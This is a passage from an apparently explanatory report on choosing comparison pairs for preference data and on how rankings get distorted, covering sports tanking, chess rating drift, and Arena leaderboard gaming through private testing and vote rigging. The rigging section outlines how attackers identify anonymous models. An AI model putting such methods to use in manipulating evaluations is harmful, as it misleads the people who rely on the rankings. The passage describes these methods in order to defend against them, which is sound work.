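Sorting did poorly in these simulations, unlike in the experiments by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who ran a full statistical test on each pair instead of relying on single judgements.

The larger limitation is that the simulation didn't include training a reward model. Each item has only a single true value, so there are no preference cycles and no features. At 550 comparisons, each item takes part in 11, whereas an answer in a typical preference dataset takes part in one. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present the method as a way to assemble data for a reward model, not as a replacement for one, but the results are better evidence about ranking 100 fixed items than about collecting training data.

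### Reward models trained on chosen pairs

Shen and colleagues trained reward models to compare eight ways of choosing pairs. The prompts came from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and the answers came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and chose 125 to 1,000 of them. An existing reward model judged the pairs in place of humans.

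Choosing pairs by D-optimality gave the best and most consistent results, both at ordering new answers and at picking the best of 500. Choosing the pairs with the closest scores and choosing those with the widest gaps both did worse. Smaller batches helped because the program could update the reward model more often. In a two-dimensional illustration, the D-optimal rule often paired many answers with the same few anchors, which resemble the reference items that some ranking software uses.

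The formula allows the two answers to respond to different prompts, in which case the judge decides which one serves its own prompt better. When Shen and colleagues allowed such pairs, every method became more efficient, and the closest-score rule improved most. That fits the two-feature example, since answers to different prompts are seldom near-copies. But the judge in this experiment was a reward model, which puts every answer on one scale. People may find it much harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

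Near-ties are more valuable if the only goal is to predict which answer wins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a very uncertain gap needs no more data if its whole confidence interval is above zero. Their rule picks the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated gap.

In one of Zhao and Jun's theoretical examples, each pair depends on a feature of its own, and all the gaps are large except one. If constants and logarithms are ignored, with ten pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, a rule that considers only uncertainty needs 10/0.1² = 1,000 labels, while theirs needs 10 + 1/0.1² = 110. Their rule also beat existing methods on real preference datasets. However, their goal treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad, although choosing the worse of two almost equal answers should do little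 harm in training. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final language model.

The largest reported reduction in labels is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). Its method trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the results the usual method achieved with 200,000. The usual method collects all its answers from the starting model. The new method updates the language model and the reward model after every 64 prompts, then collects new answers from the improved language model. It also tracks the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose pairs. Adding a small positive amount to each training signal stops performance from collapsing.

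The tenfold saving came from the whole method, so it can't be credited to the choice of pairs alone. A larger model also simulated the judge, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

### Language models trained on chosen pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested the same pairing rules on both kinds of training. Thirty open models of different sizes answered about 60,000 prompts, each rule chose one pair of answers per prompt, and a language model judged which answer was better. The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

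| Pair chosen for each prompt | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The pair with the most uncertain result | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| A likely best answer and a likely worst one | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always the same large model and small model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

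The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points for language models and 2 points for reward models as significant. Pairing two strong answers, as a Swiss tournament does at the top of the table, was worse than random choice for training both kinds of model. Pairs with large gaps in quality did much better. Choosing 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with the two rules that look for such gaps produced a better language model than using 60,000 random pairs.

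The last row shows that the best choice of pairs depends on what the data will train. Always comparing a large Qwen model with a small one produced the best language model but by far the worst reward model, probably because the answers varied too little between pairs. Random pairs worked fairly well for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that variety matters more than the size of the gap when training them.

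These results are consistent with the information formula, because a pair with a large gap in quality usually has a large difference in features, and a model in training can't yet predict which answer should win. DPO also has a different goal from estimating scores. It moves the language model towards one answer and away from another, so it benefits from a preferred answer that is clearly better.

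But the size of the gain depends on the set-up. More than half of the best-against-worst rule's advantage over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the answers. Random pairs did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though only when the dataset was large. The method also reduces the number of judgements rather than the amount of computing, since all thirty models first had to answer every prompt.

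*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that selects the prompts on which the language model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated gap. The rule gave no meaningful improvement in win rates over random choice, and each round of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. The tests used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, 10,000 training examples per setting, and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

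Both studies favoured large gaps, so the pool of answers may explain their different results. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the answers of thirty models, some much weaker than others. Oh and colleagues chose from several answers by the model they were training, which probably differed much less. Similarly, when ranking models, choosing pairs cleverly helps little if the models are close in strength.

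The active rule did have one benefit, which appeared when Oh and colleagues trained a fragile 2-billion-parameter model to be harmless. Random pairs sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse. With one judge, its average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points under random choice but stayed level under the active rule.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also reports a null result, on simulated control tasks. When a crowd of people supplied the labels by comparing recordings of a machine's behaviour, none of the active methods beat its own random version. The main experiments had used a simulated judge that never made mistakes.

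### How large the gap should be

In most experiments, DPO works best when the gap between the two answers' scores is clear but not the largest available. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested different pairs drawn from 200 answers per prompt. The best pair was usually an answer scoring two standard deviations above the average and another scoring two standard deviations below it. With these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than with conventionally chosen pairs. Pairs with small gaps did poorly, though none made the model worse than it was before DPO.

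Requiring a large rating gap between the two answers also discards data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the rejected answers fell from 3.7 to 0.9, while that of the preferred answers stayed near 6. Such pairs contain many very bad answers and few of the subtler mistakes that the model being trained probably makes.

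By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that selecting difficult pairs gave better results than other selection rules for both reward models and DPO. It measures difficulty by the gap between the scores that a DPO-trained model implicitly gives the two answers. A pair can be difficult for that model and still have an obvious winner for a human judge, so this finding doesn't necessarily support choosing pairs that people find close.

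Close pairs may also be useful with a different training method. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that they can destabilise DPO but still contain useful examples of good answers. Its method applies DPO to the easy pairs and ordinary supervised training to the difficult ones, and it did better than DPO alone on three benchmarks.

Because the results are so mixed, a team should test its rule for choosing pairs against random selection before relying on it. The team could train one reward model on 1,000 chosen pairs and another on 1,000 random ones, then see how often each predicts the judge's choice on 500 other random pairs. An accuracy of 70% on 500 pairs has a standard error of about two percentage points, so this test can detect a large gain but not a small one.

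### What close pairs cost

Judges disagree more about pairs of similar quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent judges pick the same answer 50% of the time if the answers are equally good, 63% of the time if they are 200 Elo points apart and 83% of the time at 400 points. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human judges agreed much more about three clearly different systems than about a set that included several of similar quality.

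The factor p(1 − p) already accounts for this kind of noise, so disagreement alone doesn't make close pairs a bad choice for estimating scores. Close pairs become less informative if judges are also less careful with them. Suppose judges guess on half of the even pairs but never on pairs 200 points apart. The information from an even pair then falls from 0.25 to 0.06, a third of the 0.18 from the wider pair.

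Noise can also harm training directly. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that pairs with small gaps between the responses or apparently wrong labels are common in public preference datasets. These pairs pull a model in conflicting directions during DPO, and filtering them out improved results across models and benchmarks.

Close decisions also take longer. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option. Evidence accumulates more slowly when the options are nearly equal. In the simplest version of the model, deciding on an even pair takes about 11% longer than on a pair 200 points apart, and 41% longer than on one 400 points apart. Reading takes the same time in each case, so the percentage difference in total time is smaller. An even pair gives 37% more information than one 200 points apart,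 so it would still be the better use of the judge's time.

The extra time can also serve as data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) both use decision times to estimate how strongly a person prefers an answer, so a quick choice is weighed differently from a slow one. Eye movements may help too. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), judges who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with each other more often.

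The most serious problem is that a close average can hide strong disagreement. In the two-feature example, suppose half the judges care only about accuracy and half only about brevity. Each judge has a clear preference in the trade-off pair, but each answer wins 50% of the votes. A single reward scale gives the two answers equal scores, just as it does for two near-copies. Mixed priorities like these can also produce cycles.

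Judges often disagree about which answer is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified the reasons for these disagreements in preference datasets. Most came from unclear requests or different tastes in style. Standard Bradley–Terry reward models did not distinguish these disagreements from random noise. Choosing pairs with expected results near 50% may therefore use much of the labeling budget on questions that have no single right answer.

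Rankings of models can hide disagreement between judges. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts who judged each item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Two groups of judges differed substantially on individual items but produced identical rankings of the models. Averaging over many items can be enough to rank a few models, but a reward model learns from the individual items, so the disagreements may not cancel out in the same way.

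A team can look for divisive pairs by collecting several judgements on each pair in a small random sample and recording who made each one. If the same people keep choosing the shorter answer, the disagreement is a matter of taste, and more votes won't settle it. A team can also choose the judge for each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that select the two together, for example to send medical questions to people with medical knowledge.

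### Mapping a model's own preferences

Adaptive pairing is simpler when the items are fixed and one judge compares them all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it in *Utility Engineering* to study language models' own preferences. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, so covering every pair would have taken more than a million answers per model. They chose pairs as follows:

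1. Start with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often.
2. Fit a score to each outcome. Their statistical model also estimates how much each outcome's score varies from one answer to the next.
3. Among the pairs not yet compared, find those with a small gap in score and few earlier comparisons of either outcome.
4. Ask about a random selection of these pairs, adding other random pairs if there are too few.
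5. Fit the scores again and repeat from step 3.

This procedure approximates expected information gain with less computation. Both favour pairs with unpredictable results and uncertain scores. The program never selects the same pair twice, so it can't use up its questions on one near-tie, as the entropy rule can. Mazeika and colleagues report that the procedure predicted preferences more accurately than random pairing with the same number of questions.

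They also found that larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. The procedure can optionally fill in missing pairs with the fitted model's own confident predictions and then refit the scores, but those predictions add no new evidence and could make the preferences look more orderly than they are.

The scores from this procedure apply only to the 500 outcomes. To go beyond these, Mazeika and colleagues predicted an outcome's score from the language model's internal activations while it read the description. The predictions were more accurate for larger models and for activations from deeper layers.

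## Selective entry, manipulation and changing pools

Competitors know the rules in advance and can choose what to enter, whom to face and sometimes when to lose. These choices can distort a ranking even if the pairing rule and scoring method are sound. Sports have dealt with such behaviour for decades.

### Losing on purpose

At the 2012 London Olympics, officials disqualified four women's badminton pairs, including the world champions from China, for trying to lose group matches. The organisers had set the knockout bracket in advance, so each pair could roughly predict whom it would meet if it finished first or second in its group. According to Badzine's *Round Robin, a cycle of controversies?*, the sport's world federation was already holding the draw after the group stage in other group competitions to prevent this, but did not do so for the Olympic doubles.

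For the 2016 Games, the federation added a second draw for pairs that finish second in their groups, according to Associated Press' *Badminton reacts to scandal with draw change* (2012). A pair can still try to finish second to avoid the group winner's place in the bracket, but because of the draw it can no longer pick its opponent.

An evaluation has this problem only if losing can improve a model's final place, as it can in a bracket. In a round-robin scored with a Bradley–Terry fit, one more win always raises a model's score.

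### New accounts and closed groups

In online games, some strong players open new accounts to hide their strength and meet weaker opponents, a practice called smurfing. In September 2023 Valve, the maker of the team game Dota 2, announced that it had banned 90,000 such accounts. It had also traced them to their owners' main accounts, which it could then punish too.

A player can also gain points inside a closed group. Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia, played thousands of games against other inmates, many of whom he had taught. His US rating rose above 2700, for a time the second highest in the country. Critics accused him of arranging wins for new inmates and then beating them himself to take their points. Bloodgood denied this, and had warned the United States Chess Federation (USCF, now US Chess) that closed groups could inflate ratings.

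In August 1996, the federation's delegates barred prison members' ratings from its "Top 50" lists and from use in invitations (Lieberman, 1996, *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings*). The agenda (USCF, 1996) also contains a proposal to treat a prison member's rating as if it were based on a single game once that person became a regular member, which would have let the first games against outsiders correct it quickly. Some correction is necessary even if nobody cheats, because games inside a prison can't show how its players compare with anyone outside.

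Other players gain by choosing opponents that the rating formula handles badly. FIDE has usually treated a gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%. With K at 10, a grandmaster gains 0.8 points for each win over a much weaker player. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) explains that FIDE limited the cap to one game per tournament to stop strong players from collecting points this way. The limit hurt many ordinary favourites, who scored less than 92%, so FIDE lifted it in March 2024. Since October 2025, the cap has not applied to players rated 2650 or above. *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* reports a complaint that FIDE published no analysis of the consequences.

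### Ratings that drift

Newcomers can unintentionally distort a whole rating scale. Sonas, a consultant to FIDE, found that over five years, players with a 200-point lead scored 68% on average instead of the expected 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1400, instead of the expected 8%. With K at 20, each of those opponents lost about 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 points per game. This left them slightly underrated, so they then took points from others. Sonas mainly blames the formula for first ratings, which started many newcomers too low. Players rated 1000 and 2000 eventually performed as if they were about 600 points apart.

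In March 2024, FIDE raised the ratings of 350,000 players below 2000. Under the formula Sonas proposed, each player gained 40% of the difference between their rating and 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) also set the minimum rating at 1400. First ratings now include two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, which pull extreme results towards the middle. In Sonas's simulation on real games from 2022 and 2023, these changes removed about two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores.

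US Chess has itself caused ratings to drift. In 1996 its delegates lowered the rating floors, the minimums below which players' ratings cannot fall, by 100 points without adding points elsewhere to compensate, and ratings deflated until 2000, according to US Chess (2024). The federation now monitors a reference group of established players aged 35 to 45 who have been active for several years, and tries to keep their ratings near the level of late 1997. When those ratings fall, the federation can make bonus points for unusually good results easier to earn. Glickman (2026), in *Ratings Committee Report*, describes a modest rebound after two such changes, but says ratings were still below the target.

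### Private testing on Arena

AI developers can test several unnamed versions of a model and publish the score of only one, which is similar to opening new accounts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this practice using data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its models on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private versions from Meta on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March. The researchers identified the developers by asking each model which company had made it, so the counts are approximate. Developers could withdraw versions that did badly, and the public never saw those scores.

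Arena disputed several of the findings and promised some changes. The last column shows its policy as of April 2026.

| Charge | Arena's reply | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few favoured developers could test many versions privately | Any developer may do so if there is capacity, under a policy public since March 2024 | Still allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Publishing only the best version inflates its score | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes | The score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
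| Large developers' models appear far more often | The best models appear more often, whoever made them, "to improve the user experience" | Usually equal chances, with increases for new or leading models |
| Arena stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired | It would mark retired models clearly | A public list of retired models |
| Developers can use Arena's data to train for the leaderboard | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, with no human votes | Arena still shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests |

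A written policy doesn't guarantee equal access to private testing. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs, which suggests that some developers didn't know they could run them. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like xAI or OpenAI.

The researchers asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither rule for unreleased models, which developers can still withdraw. For public models, Arena publishes the result of every completed test, and the developer can't stop a test once it has begun. To get a leaderboard score before a model's official release, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

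### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a test gives a score that is 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A developer that tests one version gets the right score on average. If it tests two equally good versions and publishes the higher score, the published score is too low only if both scores are, which happens a quarter of the time. The published score is therefore 5 points too high on average (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5).

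In a real evaluation, the errors roughly follow a bell curve. A score's standard error is about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and about 6 after 3,000. The table shows how much the best score exceeds the true score, on average, when all the versions are equally good.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
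| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests is therefore about right for luck alone, and it is still enough to change the order of the closely matched models at the top of its leaderboard. New votes reduce the effect. If the best of 27 versions starts 22 points too high and then collects 2,000 more votes, the excess falls to about 7 points when the old votes stay in the fit, and to zero when only the new ones count.

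*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from simulations: about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures require the versions' measured scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena objects that the researchers chose this spread themselves, and the paper's two figures show how much the result depends on it.

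If the versions differ in strength, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 1,000 votes. The best of ten will then score about 35 points above average, of which 27 are real and 8 are luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the chosen version is the best at pleasing Arena's voters, and a rival that tests only one version has no such choice. In one of the researchers' simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way.

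They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap between identical models is indeed unremarkable with that many votes. The experiment still illustrates the problem, since a developer could have published the 1,069 and withdrawn the other. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

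### Unequal exposure and training data

On some days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all votes, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Appearing more often doesn't by itself raise a model's Bradley–Terry score, but it narrows the error bars and gives the developer more user prompts.

The two sides disagree less than it seems about the share of open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The researchers' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, for a total of 38.6%.

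The prompts may help a developer more than the narrower error bars do. The researchers trained three copies of one model on equal amounts of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies' win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The difference between the first and the last equals about 200 Elo points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena is right that these results don't measure the gain in human votes, but they do suggest that a developer can get much better at Arena's kind of prompt without getting better in general.

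### Vote rigging

People can also vote dishonestly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites experiments in which attackers identified the model that wrote an anonymous answer and could then manipulate the ranking cheaply. Other research found several ways that dishonest voting can raise a model's rank.

New models are the most exposed to manipulation because they have few votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 honest votes against equally strong opponents, 100 dishonest votes in its favour raise its score by about 32 points. With 10,000 honest votes, they raise it by about 3. Requiring a high minimum number of votes therefore protects against manipulation as well as narrowing the error bars.

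Arena limits votes per internet address and tries to block automated voting. It also filters votes afterwards. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it discards votes from conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's identity, which make up less than 4% of the total. Limiting repeated prompts removes about another 10%. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

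These filters can miss someone who votes honestly except when one particular model appears. An evaluator can look for this by comparing the public votes on each model with a smaller set of votes from recruited judges. A large difference is a reason to investigate the votes on that model, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the two groups may have different tastes. The evaluator should also avoid telling developers the names of their anonymous entries during the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that Arena's practice of telling developers these names may make manipulation easier.

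### Comparing scores from different years

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so scores from separate years aren't comparable by themselves. Suppose an evaluator sets the average of each year's pool to 1,000, and next year's models are all 200 points stronger. The average model then scores 1,000 in both years, so the ratings don't show the improvement.

Models that stay in the pool unchanged, called anchors, solve this. If an anchor's rating falls from 1,100 to 900, the pool has improved by 200 points, and the evaluator can add 200 to all the new ratings to put them on the old scale. With 1,000 judgements per anchor in each year, the evaluator can estimate the shift to within about 30 points using one anchor, or about 15 using four. Chess has no players whose skill stays fixed, so it has to rely on something like US Chess's reference group.

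Arena links ratings from different years by keeping old votes in its calculation, including votes on retired models. But people cast the old votes on a different mix of prompts. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts.

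Singh and colleagues simulated votes on four models as the tasks shifted from one kind to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking completely. The simulated models' skills varied greatly between tasks (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the effect on a real leaderboard is probably smaller.

Anchors can also reveal this kind of change. If one anchor led another by 80 points last year and leads by 20 this year, and chance can't explain the difference, the prompts or the judges must have changed. No single correction will then make the two years comparable. The evaluator can have the anchors and the new models answer last year's prompts, or report the two years separately.

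To keep anchors useful, an evaluator should:

- Choose models with downloadable weights and run them with the same software and settings each time. Models behind a company's public interface may change without notice.
- Spread the anchors over the range of strengths, so that every new model has one close to its level, and include several developers.
- Add each new anchor at least one full period before retiring an old one. Errors build up with every handover. If each is accurate to within 15 points, four in a row are accurate to within about 30.
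- Give every changed model a new name. In March 2026, for example, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image model Grok Imagine, to separate it from the current one.

### Rules to publish before the first comparison

An organiser who chooses the rules after seeing results can favour an entrant without meaning to. The team with twelve models and 3,000 judgements could publish these in advance:

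1. Each developer may enter up to two versions and can't withdraw either after the first judgement. The team publishes both scores. With 500 judgements per model, the better of two equal versions will score about 9 points too high on average, and readers can allow for this only if they see both.
2. Developers may try out other versions in a separate test. Those judgements never count towards the ranking, and the team publishes the number of versions tested.
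3. An entry is one exact version with fixed settings. If the developer changes it, it becomes a new entry and starts without results.
4. Every pair gets 45 or 46 judgements on a stated mix of prompts, and each model comes first half of the time. If the team later shows some models more often, it publishes the sampling rates and the reason.
5. A tie counts as half a win, and the scores come from a Bradley–Terry fit. The team also publishes the win-rate matrix.
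6. The evaluation ends after 3,000 judgements, even if the top two models are still almost level.
7. The team removes a model only for reasons on a published list, which are the same for all developers. The model's name and results stay public.
8. Two of the twelve models are anchors and will return next year. With 500 judgements each in both years, they will determine the shift between the two scales to within about 30 points.
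9. The team decides how to detect suspicious votes before it sees which models they favour. It can keep the details private until the end so that cheats can't work around them, but it publishes the number of votes it excludes.
10. Changes to the rules apply only from the next evaluation. The team first recalculates the old results under the new rules, as far as the data allow, and publishes both versions.
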